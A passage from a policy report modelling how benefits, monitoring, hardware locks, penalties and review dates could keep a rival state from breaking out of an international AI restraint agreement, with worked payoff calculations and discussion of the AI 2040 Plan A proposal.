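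The result depends on why breakout has become more valuable. In Gan's payoffs, a country that complies expects half of the strategic control after the pause, so cooperation also becomes more valuable when control does. If the value of control doubles from 4 to 8, breakout is worth 6.4, but the value of cooperation rises to 4.3 and that of a race rises to 2.2. The critical window becomes 8.9 months, and the last date falls at about month 11. This date is close to the worst case, because it starts to move later again if the value of control rises further.

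So a rising prize weakens a temporary pause, after which both countries resume, much less than it weakens a bargain in which the recipient gives up frontier AI for good. A recipient that gives up frontier AI gets no share of the larger prize by complying, so its situation is closer to the case where only T rises, unless its benefits rise as well.

Both calculations assume that governments don't plan ahead, because Gan solves the game for one review period at a time. At each date the two sides compare complying with breaking out now. They don't consider breaking out later, or how the other side will act as the last workable date approaches. If both governments expected the pause to fail in month 19, they might well break out sooner. But Gan points out that repeated renewal could make an agreement easier to sustain, since a government that cheated would also lose future cooperation.

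### Paying the follower to comply

Gan's model does not include a payment from the leader to keep the pause going, but one is easy to add. The calculations below are again this report's own and use Gan's original payoffs.

Suppose the leader gives the follower a benefit b after verifying that the follower complied. Cooperation is then worth 2.5 + b to the follower and 2.5 − b to the leader. The other payoffs don't change, because the leader gives nothing after a breakout or a race. Three conditions have to hold.

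- The follower prefers complying: m ≥ ln[2.2/(1.5 + b)]/w.
- The leader prefers the agreement to a race: m ≤ (1.5 − b)/27.
- The leader prefers complying to its own breakout: m ≥ ln[2.2/(1.5 − b)]/12.

The 12 in the last condition is the number of months the follower takes to respond to a breakout by the leader. Gan assumes it is 12 at every date.

At month 24 the follower's catch-up time is 5.74 months. With no payment, deterring it takes 0.067 findings a month, but each country will fund at most 0.056. A payment b of about 0.15 gives the follower more to lose, so 0.050 is enough, which is the most the leader will fund. This payment, worth a tenth of what each country gains from cooperation, therefore restores the agreement. The follower ends up with about 1.30 after paying for monitoring. The leader ends up with 1.0, the same as in a race, because it spends its whole gain on monitoring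 and the payment.

A larger payment would extend the pause, but it would also make the leader's own compliance less rewarding. If the payment exceeds about 0.24, the last condition fails and the leader is tempted to break out itself. At that limit, the follower's window has to be at least 5.0 months, which it is until month 27 or 28. Payments can therefore extend this pause by at most eight or nine months. MacLeod and Malcomson's limit on what dividing the gains differently can achieve applies here too.

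As the breakout payoff rises, the leader can't pay the follower as much, because its own temptation to break out grows along with the follower's. If T is 3.5 for both countries, the pause can hold until about month 10 without a payment and about month 13 with the best one.

The timing of the payment matters as much as its size. If the leader pays at the start of the review period, the follower keeps b whatever it does next, and its condition for complying becomes

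e^(−mw)·(3.2 + b) + (1 − e^(−mw))·(1.0 + b) ≤ 2.5 + b.

The b on the left adds up to b, which cancels the b on the right and leaves the original deterrence bound. The payment therefore doesn't affect the follower's choice, but it leaves the leader less to spend on monitoring.

Paying at the end of the period unless monitors have found a secret programme is better, but not good enough. Monitors miss most secret programmes in this example, and a follower that cheated undetected would collect both the benefit and the gains from breakout. The next table compares the options for a payment of 0.15.

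| When the leader pays | Critical window (months) | Last date (month) |
|---|---|---|
| No payment | 6.89 | 18.9 |
| In advance | 7.66 | About 16 |
| At the end, unless monitors have found a breakout | 7.07 | About 18 |
| Only after verified compliance | 5.75 | About 24 |

A badly timed benefit is worse than none. A benefit helps only if a follower who cheats successfully doesn't receive it. The absence of an alarm can't prove that the follower hasn't cheated, so the leader has to wait until a successful breakout would have become visible. The follower then has to trust the leader to deliver the benefit, and because Gan's game ends with the period, it includes no punishment for a leader who doesn't.

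The assumption about the leader's window matters even more. More chips should make a secret American programme faster too, so there is little reason to assume the follower would always have twelve months to respond. Gan also works out a case in which this window starts at twelve months and shrinks as computing power grows. The leader's temptation to cheat then sets the limit, and the pause can hold only until month 12.4. If the leader paid the follower 0.15, the pause would end sooner, at about month 5, because the leader is the country most likely to cheat and would have less reason to comply. A small payment from the follower to the leader would extend the pause to about month 14.

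## Which benefits could grow along with the breakout payoff?

A provider could promise to raise its payments by a set percentage every year, but nobody knows how fast the breakout payoff will grow, so the percentage would be a guess. It would be safer to offer a benefit that becomes more valuable for the same reasons breakout does. Clare and colleagues divide what a leading AI state could share into three kinds: the resources used to develop AI, access to finished AI systems, and part of the money AI earns. To suit a restraint agreement, a benefit should become more valuable as AI improves, arrive gradually, and keep growing even if frontier development stops.

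### Chips, access and money

Development resources include computing power, data, skilled people and knowledge of training methods. They become more useful as AI improves, but they also make breakout easier. For example, a shipment of chips that adds 10 to the promised value and 12 to D weakens the agreement. Clare and colleagues cite models of AI competition in which a lagging state that receives shared technology gets close enough to the leader to join a race it would otherwise have avoided.

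Computing power is easier to control if the provider rents it out through the cloud, because the provider can increase, reduce or withdraw it at any time. Cloud companies could also classify their customers' workloads to check that nobody is training a dangerous model. The agreement should specify a share of total capacity, because a fixed number of chips soon becomes trivial. If capacity grows 2.6-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI measured, a fixed allotment that starts at 1% of the total falls below 0.01% in five years. Skills and training methods are a worse choice, since the provider can never take them back.

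A provider can easily withdraw access to its AI systems, because a recipient that uses a model over the internet never holds a copy. *Sharing the AI Windfall*, an essay on how the United States could use benefits to win international agreements, says the provider could adjust access by offering models one to three generations old, limiting their speed, filtering their answers, or supplying narrow systems for uses such as healthcare. As long as the provider keeps improving its models, access becomes more valuable each year, and the recipient's companies and hospitals come to depend on it.

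That dependence also gives a recipient a reason to refuse. Clare and colleagues warn that a state that has planned around these benefits could be more vulnerable after losing them than if it had never had them. In January 2025, ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude were all unavailable in China, so access would be a new benefit there, but the Chinese government might not want essential services that the US could switch off.

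Under a joint halt, access would probably stop being scarce, because developers behind the frontier would catch up and the recipient could get an equivalent system elsewhere. In an interview (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, describes a slowdown in which companies in several countries reach the permitted level and AI becomes a commodity. The computing power to run many copies would stay scarce for longer.

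Money is the most flexible benefit, because the recipient can spend it on anything. A share of AI income grows with that income, unlike a fixed sum. Clare and colleagues describe two ways to provide such a share. Under the Windfall Clause, proposed in 2019, AI companies promise to give away part of any future profits above a very high threshold, such as a tangible fraction of world output. Under an "AI Growth Bond", a public fund buys shares in AI companies and distributes the dividends.

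In a restraint agreement, the fund would have to keep the shares itself. A recipient that owned them outright would still own them after breaking out, and would lose only any value the breakout took off the shares.

Any benefit has to be something the recipient would lose by leaving the agreement. Clare and colleagues note that AI may spread so widely through ordinary trade that deliberate sharing is redundant. Cheap AI that a state gets whether or not it complies makes the state richer but gives it no reason to comply.

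The provider can supply every benefit in the next table gradually, but it can cut off only some of them. These judgements are this report's own.

| Benefit | As AI improves | If frontier development stops | After a breakout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Older chips lose value beside newer ones | Deliveries can keep growing | The recipient keeps them |
| Share of cloud computing power | Gains value | Grows with chip production | The provider can cut it off |
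| Skills and training methods | Gain value | Progress slows | The recipient keeps them |
| Access to AI systems | Gains value | Loses scarcity as others catch up | The provider can cut it off |
| Fixed payments | Stay the same | Stay the same | The provider can stop them |
| Share of AI income | Gains value | Grows for some years, then slows | The provider can stop it |

### A contract for a fixed share

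A share of AI income is the easiest of these to analyse. The derivation and numbers here are again this report's own, and they assume that the provider pays. Let Y be the provider's yearly AI income, growing at a rate h, and let the recipient get a share s of it for as long as it complies. The promised value is then

V = sY/(r − h).

Suppose breakout is always worth k years of that income, so that D = kY. The recipient stays if V is at least D. Income appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves

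s ≥ k(r − h).

With r = 8%, h = 5% and k = 5, the share has to be 15%. If AI income is 100 at signing, breakout is worth 500 and the recipient gets 15 in the first year. About fourteen years later, income has doubled to 200 and breakout is worth 1,000. The same 15% share then pays the recipient 30 a year, so it never needs to change.

Payments set as a share of AI income can also adjust after a surprise. If a breakthrough raised both AI income and the breakout payoff by half, the payments would rise by half too. The two governments wouldn't have to agree on whether a breakthrough had happened or what it was worth.

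The value of k depends on what a state could earn by breaking out. Suppose that, after allowing for costs and risks, breakout would bring the recipient an income equal to a fraction x of Y, growing at a rate h′. Breakout is then worth xY/(r − h′), and the share needed is

s = x·(r − h)/(r − h′).

If the two incomes grow at the same rate, s equals x. As in the example above, a state that could expect 15% of AI income by breaking out needs 15% to stay in the agreement.

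### When the share is too small

A state with its own frontier AI might be able to grow its income faster than the provider does, at least for a time. If an early lead compounds, as Davidson thinks it might for the largest economies, the state's growth rate, h′, is higher than the provider's, h. Raising h′ from 5% to 7% makes breakout worth 15 years of AI income instead of five, and the recipient then needs a 45% share.

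A pause also causes trouble, because AI income may level off while breakout stays attractive. Suppose income grows at 5% for ten years and then stops growing, and breakout is still worth five years of income. From year ten, the recipient needs a share of 40%. If it foresees the end of growth, a constant 15% isn't enough even at the start, because at signing the promised payments are worth only about 268 and breakout is worth 500. The parties could solve this by agreeing at signing on a share of 15% for ten years and 40% after that, which is worth exactly 500.

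Cheaper chips and better methods could raise the breakout payoff even after AI income stopped growing. The next table shows the constant share needed once growth has settled at each listed rate.

| Growth of AI income | Years of income that breakout is worth | Share needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | 15% |
| 5% | 15 | 45% |
| None | 5 | 40% |
| None | 10 | 80% |
| None | 15 | 120% |

If income has stopped growing, the recipient needs all of it to match a breakout payoff worth 12.5 years of income. No fixed share can match a higher payoff, and the provider would surely give up long before reaching that point.

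AI income can also be a poor measure of what AI is worth. If several companies sold equivalent systems during a halt, they would compete on price, and their income could fall even as their customers got increasing value from AI. The provider could also shrink the payments by defining AI income narrowly or booking it under another part of a business. A share of the provider's national output would be harder to manipulate and would include the gains to customers, but it would also change with harvests, recessions and many other factors unrelated to AI.

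### When the prize is power

These formulas all treat breakout as something money can match. But part of its value may be positional, meaning it depends on how a state stands relative to others. A government might want frontier AI to dominate its rivals or to be safe from them, and extra wealth may not achieve either.

Suppose the recipient has resources of 40 and the provider has 100. Ten years later, the benefits have raised the recipient's resources to 60, but AI has raised the provider's to 200. The recipient is 50% richer, but its resources have fallen from 40% of the provider's to 30%. It might be pleased with the economic gains and still want to leave the agreement because it is weaker relative to the provider.

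*Sharing the AI Windfall* calls a transfer benefit-sharing if it leaves the balance of power roughly where it was, and power-sharing if it significantly empowers the recipient. The essay describes the line between them as blurry, because very large payments that the provider can't revoke also shift power. It argues that benefits alone would probably not persuade China to stop developing extremely advanced AI. China might fear that the United States would break its promises once it had sole control of the technology, and might even attack American data centres to stop it from gaining that control.

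According to the essay, the provider can offer security and influence as well as money. It could share missile defences, early-warning systems and protection against cyberattacks, or extend its nuclear umbrella to some states. It could commit to building AI that refuses commands to threaten other countries. It could also give the recipient "control rights", a say in how and when to use the most advanced systems. These rights become more valuable as the systems become more capable, so the two states would not need to keep renegotiating how much control the recipient gets.

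How much a guarantee helps depends on whether the recipient wants safety or dominance. Two states can both be safe, so the provider may be able to reassure the recipient without giving up much. But the provider could never agree to be dominated, so no guarantee would satisfy a recipient that wanted dominance. Most recipients probably care more about safety, but a government that wanted dominance would have good reason to claim that it did too.

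Guarantees from a provider with far better AI are also hard to believe, for the same reasons that late payments are. One of the essay's suggestions is to move in small, reversible steps. For instance, China might halt its AI programme without dismantling it, so that it could restart if the United States cheated. This would make the agreement safer for China to join but would keep China's breakout payoff high.

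A joint halt avoids much of this difficulty. If the provider also stops, the recipient is safe from the frontier systems the provider would otherwise have built, and that safety is worth more the more powerful those systems would have been. The provider's restraint may therefore be the benefit that grows most closely with the recipient's fears, as long as the recipient can verify it.

Smaller states often want independence, which is another positional good. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, argue that past efforts to share benefits rarely reduced imbalances of power. For example, poorer countries have provided genetic resources for medical research, but despite several international agreements they usually haven't received the resulting benefits, such as pandemic products. They fear that AI benefit-sharing will further concentrate power in the United States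 and China. A state that wanted its own AI so that it could depend less on those two would gain little from a subscription to an American model.

### Would a slowdown leave more to share?

If slower AI development still made the world vastly richer, the provider could afford generous terms. In AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, but "we're not exactly de-growthers," Kokotajlo told Semafor. *AI 2040* recommends the plan and presents its effects as predictions.

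According to Rodriguez and Cox, economic output in the scenario is growing by about 85% a year by 2032–33. Countries later limit growth to one doubling a year by capping computing power and trading permits for it. AI development pauses in the mid-2030s at a level above top human experts. By 2036–37, only 8% of Americans have jobs, and a citizens' dividend provides income for people who have lost their jobs.

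If output doubled every year, a payment tied to it would grow from 15 to 480 in five years. Such wealth could also weaken the temptation to break out, because people whose material needs are more than met gain less from getting richer. The remaining temptation would mostly be to improve one's standing relative to others.

But the breakout payoff would grow on this path too. Kokotajlo warns that if the deal collapsed after years of chip production, states would race with perhaps ten or even a hundred times as much computing power as before. Suppose five doublings multiply AI income by 32 while the breakout payoff rises a hundredfold. A payoff once worth five years of income would then be worth almost 16 years of income, and at the same r and h the recipient would need about three times its original share.

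Davidson has criticised the plan for piling up "dry tinder" in this way. The plan's remedy is to destroy the data centres built after the deal if the deal breaks down. This would lower the breakout payoff but also destroy much of what produced the income.

*AI 2040* also differs from a strict benefits-for-restraint bargain because it lets other countries catch up with the frontier and use what they build. A recipient that had given up frontier AI would share in the growth only through trade and whatever the provider gave it.

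Many economists doubt that the growth would come so fast. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, expect AI capabilities to keep surging and accept that standard growth theory allows explosive growth, but they consider growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They suggest 4–5% as a more reasonable baseline, which would still double the economy in about 15 years.

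They object that too many conditions would have to hold at once. Automation would have to spread quickly through the whole economy, and people would have to keep spending heavily on what machines produce instead of on personal services or goods that need scarce materials. Firms would need buyers for the extra output and reasons to invest. AI would have to automate research without also causing cyberattacks that destroyed much of the gain. Moll and Imas have bet that US growth per person will stay below 15% every year through 2033.

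Other forecasts cover a wide range, but few come close to yearly doubling. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models three paths to 2030, from a mild one where AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth to an extreme one where AI does almost half of today's cognitive work and growth reaches 15% a year. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a survey of economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, skilled forecasters and the public, the median growth forecast was 2.5% in every group. The economists, on average, gave a 14% probability to a scenario of very rapid AI progress by 2030. Even in that scenario, the median economist expected changes comparable to those in some of the most productive periods in recent American history.

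An agreement that restricted AI more tightly could reduce growth further. In simulations by RAND, a research organisation, an economy that embraced AI agents grew an average of 3.8 percentage points a year faster than one that limited AI to tools. The simulations assume that developers solve the safety problems, which a pause is meant to give them time to do.

The gap between 4% and 100% reflects disagreement about how capable AI will be and, as Moll and Imas show, about how fast capability turns into output. No country has ever come close to doubling its output every year, so a provider would be unwise to sign an agreement that depended on such growth.

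Slow growth wouldn't necessarily ruin the bargain, because if AI added little to output, the economic part of the breakout payoff would be smaller too. A fixed share works least well when capabilities surge but output doesn't, which is roughly what Moll and Imas expect. Frontier AI could then give a state a great deal of military power while the income available to share grew by only a few per cent a year.

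### How much there is to share today

AI revenue is growing very fast, but it is still small compared with the economy of a major power. Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $81 billion at the end of October 2026 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026*, 2026). *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) cites an estimate of nearly $200 billion a year for the whole generative AI market. A 15% share of that market would be about $30 billion a year, or about 0.15% of China's annual output of roughly $20 trillion. Iran received sanctions relief worth about half that dollar amount per year for its interim freeze in 2013, although its economy is far smaller than China's.

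OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026. You and Bye expect that if AI progress stopped, revenue would still grow for a while as more customers adopted existing systems. If the two companies' revenue passed $300 billion a year and progress then froze in August 2027, they think AI would eventually become a trillion-dollar industry. A 15% share of revenue would then be worth $150 billion a year. But growth from adoption slows significantly after a few years, so this is much stronger evidence that a revenue share would work early in a pause than that it would work for decades.

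OpenAI's growth may already be slowing. It ended November with annualised revenue of $50 billion, about the same as two months earlier, according to Landymore (2026) in *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*. Insiders largely blamed the disappointing debut of its newest model. Anthropic warns in a filing that its growth may slow sharply, as Ehsan (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion*. A recipient paid out of company revenue would bear these risks even if its breakout payoff were still rising.

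Revenue also overstates what the companies could give away. Landymore puts OpenAI's operating loss at $13.5 billion in the last quarter, so a share of its profits would currently be worth nothing. Anthropic has committed to $900.9 billion in purchases and leases, nearly all for computing. That is about eleven times its yearly revenue. A halt might improve the companies' finances at first, because they could spend less developing new models, but they would still have to pay for the computing capacity they had ordered, even if their income levelled off.

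A provider's government could instead pay from general taxation. The United Nations target for foreign aid, 0.7% of national income, would come to more than $200 billion a year for the United States, several times what a 15% share of today's AI revenue would bring. But Clare and colleagues report that only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded that target in 2023, and voters would probably be even less willing to send that much to a rival than to poor countries.

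## What can an agreement change when benefits fall behind?

If neither AI income nor taxation can supply enough benefits, the provider can still try to hold down the breakout payoff. Since D = pZ − K − X − F, an agreement can make breakout less likely to succeed, less valuable, more expensive or more heavily punished. It can also end before D exceeds the benefits. The calculations below are this report's own except where a source is cited.

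### Limits on training and research

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would lower p and raise K. States would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP (arithmetic operations), approve and monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller ones alone. They would also locate existing AI chips, track new ones and monitor what the chips do. A state that wanted to break out would first have to assemble thousands of unmonitored chips.

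The upper limit is below the scale of models that already exist. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴. States could keep using such models but couldn't train new ones at that scale.

A fixed limit on computation becomes less effective as methods improve, because the same amount produces a more capable model. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the computation needed for a given ability falls 3-fold to 60-fold a year. The next table shows how soon a state could train a model as capable as gpt-oss-120B below each limit. The 1.5-fold rate is an invented figure for a world where restrictions on research work well.

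| Yearly fall in computation needed | Below 10²⁴ FLOP (no longer prohibited) | Below 10²² FLOP (no longer monitored) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 4 years | 15 years |
| 3-fold | 1.5 years | 5.7 years |
| 60-fold | 5 months | 1.5 years |

The restrictions on research therefore matter more over a long agreement than the limit on training. Scher and colleagues would ban research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. Barnett, who works at the same institute, suggests tracking researchers and interviewing them regularly. Few people can meaningfully advance the frontier, so colleagues might notice if some of them disappeared into a secret programme. But researchers can move to a country that refuses to cooperate, and tracking them achieves much less once AI can do the research.

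A provider can't wait until the benefits fall behind to introduce these limits. Barnett sorts the ways governments could lose control by how hard they are to reverse. A state that refuses inspections this year might accept them next year, but scattered chips are difficult to gather up again, and better training methods are almost impossible to take back. A dangerous model is also hard to take back, because training one may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips but running it takes only a few. The leading open models fit into about a terabyte, which makes their deletion hard to prove. Delay therefore lowers K permanently, and a provider that waited for D to grow too large might find that the limits no longer worked.

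The limits have drawbacks. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would forgo useful AI, give up the American lead, hurt industry and financial markets, and risk leaking secrets to inspectors. The limits could also reduce the benefits. If states stopped trusting the chip monitors, Barnett's last resort is to switch the chips off and let rivals verify that they are off. That would end the AI services the provider was offering and the income that paid for the other benefits.

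Other critics think a halt would last too long. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), arms treaties tend to fall apart, so states should get what they want from a deal within a decade or two. Stopping technical progress for longer might also require measures that look authoritarian. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* adds that if the race will resume anyway, it should resume early and under good conditions. Scher and colleagues would keep the halt for as long as safety requires, potentially decades, because they consider even a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable, but this doesn't make a long halt more likely to survive.

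### A slowdown with open research

AI Futures Project's *Plan A* would let AI keep improving, slowly and in public. The United States and China make a deal in 2029, then raise the permitted level of AI together, at the same rate, from the early 2030s. During a pause in the mid-2030s, they use the best permitted systems to work on alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals its developers intend. Superintelligence arrives in 2040, ten years later than it would have without the deal. Rodriguez and Cox write that the pause can continue indefinitely if alignment is still unsolved by then.

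Smaller countries that follow the rules get data centres on their territory, access to the AI and a share of the wealth. Astral Codex Ten calls this a nice gesture, because hardly any of them could do much with AI on their own.

An agreement could make all AI research open. *Total research transparency would be nice*, from Planned Obsolescence, describes a system in which anyone could see what an AI company's researchers see and run the experiments they can run. Only the models' weights, customers' data and a few other sensitive items would stay private. Companies and countries behind the frontier would then catch up, and nobody could gain a long lead from unpublished discoveries. Outsiders, including researchers at rival companies, could also see whether a company was breaking the rules.

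Open research reduces the part of Z that a recipient would get from knowing what others don't. It also makes breakout cheaper, because a cheat can use everybody's methods. In the earlier example, pZ is 200, K is 50, X is 30 and F is 20, so D is 100. Suppose open research gives a compliant state 80 of the 200 and cuts K, the cost of a breakout programme, from 50 to 20. D then falls to 120 − 20 − 30 − 20 = 50. But if the compliant state gets only 20 of the 200, D rises to 110. Open research therefore lowers D only if compliant states gain more from it than a cheat saves.

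A secret breakout would have to rely on hidden chips. According to Astral Codex Ten, AI Futures Project estimates that the two governments could find about 98.5% of existing chips, and that a project using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

A rough calculation gives a similar answer. If research speed grows with the square root of computing power, 1.5% of the chips provide about 12% of the speed, so work that would take all the chips 18 months would take the hidden ones 12 years if methods didn't improve. If better methods made the hidden chips three times as effective every year, the project would need less than four years. With a yearly gain of 1.5 times, it would need about six. In the discussion of its launch post, AI Futures Project says the plan includes significant attempts to slow progress in algorithms. The ten-year margin seems to depend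 on those attempts, because the hidden project would get every improvement that was published openly.

The plan relies on "mutually assured compute destruction" to deter an open breakout. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* describes the United States putting nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, with chips that need encrypted messages from China to keep running. If China detected that the United States had broken the deal, it would destroy the chips. A state that broke out would lose most of the chips it needed to succeed, which lowers p, and much of its AI economy, which raises F.

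Under the plan, American companies would lose some of the most valuable secrets in the world, and the United States would lose much of its lead over China. Planned Obsolescence, whose author works at METR, favors the idea but predicts that a more limited plan based on outside auditors will have to suffice.

In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that a shared fear of AI doesn't settle who keeps the lead, who sets the limits or how to divide the gains. In Friedman's view, the plan avoids this bargaining problem by giving China much of what it would want, which makes China more willing to comply but also gives the United States more reason to leave. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticizes the plan for having no decision procedures. Governments would see each other's research without having agreed on how to decide what to forbid. The AI Futures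 Project itself puts the chance that something like the plan happens at 5–20%.

Some people also oppose open publication because they worry about safety. One commenter on the launch post expects somebody to publish an algorithm so efficient that modest hardware could run a superhuman AI. The commenter would restrict such knowledge to cleared researchers and station Chinese and American staff in each other's laboratories. The reply was that both governments would then have the algorithm, and each could run it without the other knowing. Secrecy reduces the number of states that can break out but makes breakout more valuable to those that still can. A provider should therefore prefer secrecy if it fears many small recipients and openness if it mainly fears China.

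### Locks on the chips and larger punishments

States could also build limits into the hardware. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, mentions proposals in which signatories hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure and can stop its use by withholding them. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that an agreement is more stable if the first state to defect gains little. Keys help because the other side can withhold them before a breakout has produced much.

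Let q be the chance that withholding the key stops a breakout in time. The payoff becomes

D = (1 − q)·pZ − K − X − F.

With the same numbers as before, a q of 50% reduces D from 100 to zero. But if pZ then grows by 10% a year, D reaches 172 in year ten, compared with 444 without the lock. To hold D at 100 for those ten years, q would have to rise from zero to 63%. A lock of constant quality therefore only delays the problem, and locks have to keep improving for as long as the prize grows.

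That could be difficult, because chips made before the agreement may have no locks, and states will look for ways to defeat the new ones. Barnett warns that even a suspicion of tampering could undermine mutual verification. The keys also create a new risk for a compliant recipient, because the provider could threaten to withhold its key unless the recipient accepted smaller benefits. That risk would make the agreement less valuable to the recipient. If each state holds the other's key, neither can make that threat as easily. Finke assumes that no such keys will exist, which leaves a state's reputation as its main reason to comply.

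A different way to keep up with a growing prize is to make the punishment grow too. Manheim (2026), in *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, proposes that states publicly agree to punish any defector by more than it gained. If G is the gain before punishment, the penalty is m times that gain, and states carry it out with probability π, then

D = G·(1 − πm).

If π is the chance of punishment and m is the penalty as a multiple of the gain G, breakout brings no expected net gain when πm is at least 1, however large G becomes. With a 50% chance of punishment, the penalty would have to be at least twice the gain. Manheim's proposal would be easy to adopt and needs no new machinery. Its main weakness is that π may be low, because a state that had gained an enormous advantage might be impossible to punish. Manheim also hopes that a superintelligence created by a defection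 would take the agreement as guidance on how to remedy that defection, but this is a demanding assumption about a system nobody has built.

### Review dates and gradual relaxation

A shorter agreement needs a smaller completion payment to keep its parties from breaking out. Suppose again that D grows by 10% a year from 100, r is 5%, and the legal freedom to develop frontier AI is worth 100 whenever the agreement ends. A five-year agreement then needs a completion payment of 65, worth 51 at signing, compared with 172, worth 104 at signing, for the ten-year agreement.

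The provider loses some of that saving if it wants to renew. Paying 65 in year five and 172 in year ten would cost 155 in today's terms, 50% more than a single ten-year agreement. The provider could reduce this cost by making the 65 payable only if the agreement ends in year five. A recipient that left then would have 165, including the value of its freedom to restart. Renewing would be worth 212 to it, so it would stay even without receiving the 65.

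Finke examined eight arms control and environmental arrangements and found none that specified conditions under which the whole treaty would lapse. The arrangements mostly set out how a dissatisfied state may leave. Finke recommends the following for a limit on training computation.

- The first phase lasts five years, during which a new organisation works out the conditions for relaxing the limit.
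- If the parties can't agree on those conditions, they may extend the agreement by two years or end it.
- The conditions must address rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption.
- In extraordinary circumstances, a state may withdraw with four months' notice.

The notice period matches the fastest construction of a frontier data centre to date. Finke is concerned that a state outside the agreement could suddenly obtain enough chips to catch up, leaving the signatories little time to respond. If no outside state had a realistic chance of catching up, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause, because states have used such clauses controversially. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and many other members still don't recognise its departure.

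A fixed end date is easy to verify and has many precedents, but it doesn't depend on whether AI has become safe. Finke also warns that if developers are confident the parties won't renew the agreement, they will spend the remaining time preparing to race. This preparation lowers K, which makes an early breakout more tempting. It also makes waiting to restart legally more attractive, so the completion payment might not have to change much. The larger danger is that every state would be ready to move quickly on the day the agreement ends. The parties could also restrict preparation, but Finke expects that to make the agreement harder to enforce.

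This is why Finke prefers to raise the limit in steps, each taken once experts and governments agree that it is safe. Each increase gives compliant states some of what they could otherwise get only by breaking out. It also moves them closer to the frontier, so any later breakout would be shorter. D falls only if the first effect is larger than the second, and the second could easily be larger if the most valuable systems are still some way above the limit.

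Regular reviews would also let the provider raise benefits that had fallen behind. But if each review sets the benefits to match D, the recipient profits from increasing D. Suppose it can raise its breakout payoff by 10 by doing something the agreement permits, such as training more engineers. If the next review is five years away, the extra benefits are worth 7.8 today, so the recipient gains by doing so if the cost is lower. If the next review is one year away, they are worth 9.5. More frequent reviews keep the benefits closer to D but give the recipient a stronger incentive to become more dangerous, in addition to any reason to hold out for a more generous deal.

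The provider could refuse to compensate for increases in D that the recipient caused. It would then have to distinguish them from increases due to cheaper chips or better methods elsewhere, and the recipient would still be more tempted to leave. A formula based on something the recipient can't influence, such as worldwide chip prices, would avoid rewarding the recipient for raising D, but the benefits could again diverge from D.

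### The computing power that builds up in a pause

All these designs gain time, but computing power may accumulate in the meantime. Kokotajlo warned that under Plan A it could grow perhaps tenfold or even a hundredfold. This buildup, known as an overhang, would speed up any race that followed the agreement's collapse.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models the period from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that beats top human experts at virtually everything. In the model, this period lasts 18 months at full speed. By Gan's equations, a company that started with ten times as much computing power would take about eight months, and one with a hundred times as much would take about three. Other states would then have far less time to respond to a breakout.

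Forethought's essay argues that this "dry tinder" also increases the number of projects able to race, as more companies and countries acquire enough chips and software. A defector could gain a large advantage almost at once by adopting software techniques that the agreement had banned. How much this matters depends on what would have happened without the agreement. If rapid, uncontrolled progress was 99% likely to kill everyone anyway, speeding it up does little extra harm. If a shortage of chips would have kept progress slow and the risk at 10%, a large stock of unused computing power could make that risk much higher.

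Destroying the data centres built since the deal would remove the extra chips but leave the knowledge. If methods had become 1.5 times as efficient every year for five years, they would be 7.6 times as efficient, and a state with only its original chips could cover Gan's 18 months of progress in about nine months.

An agreement could instead stop the chips from accumulating. In the discussion of Plan A, one contributor favours letting research continue while heavily restricting the supply of computing power, and thinks this might gain 15 to 30 years. It would leave fewer chips available for a breakout, but would sacrifice much of the growth that is meant to pay for everything else in Plan A.

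Gan finds that an overhang doesn't always make a pause more dangerous. The model separates the danger of operating an AI system, which builds up every month, from the danger of each advance in capability. It covers one company whose computing power doubles every six months, and leaves out rivals and the temptation to cheat. If the company pauses for a year and learns nothing about safety, it spends another year operating its current system, but its extra computing power then gets it through the later, more dangerous stages faster.

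If the year-long pause comes at the start, when the model is still fairly safe, the chance of catastrophe falls by 4.7 percentage points. A pause that begins after month 12.8 of the 18 raises that chance, because the company spends the year operating a much more dangerous model. This comparison assumes advancing twice as fast creates only twice as much danger per month. If the danger grew more steeply with speed, even an early pause could make catastrophe more likely.

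Pauses help far more when the company uses them for safety research. In Gan's scenario, the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%. A year-long pause at the start, with research computing moved to safety, lowers it to 15%. Starting the pause later is better only if stronger models make safety research more productive and early lessons lose their value. If safety research becomes three times as productive by the end and half the early knowledge fades, the best time to start is month 9.2, but waiting until then lowers the remaining risk only from 30% to 27%.

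These results for safety pauses assume that the company restarts at its old pace. After a year its computing power has quadrupled, so it needs to use only an eighth of its chips for research to match that pace, down from half. To get the same result, an agreement has to limit how quickly states restart as well as when, but a state that has just broken out has no reason to restart slowly.
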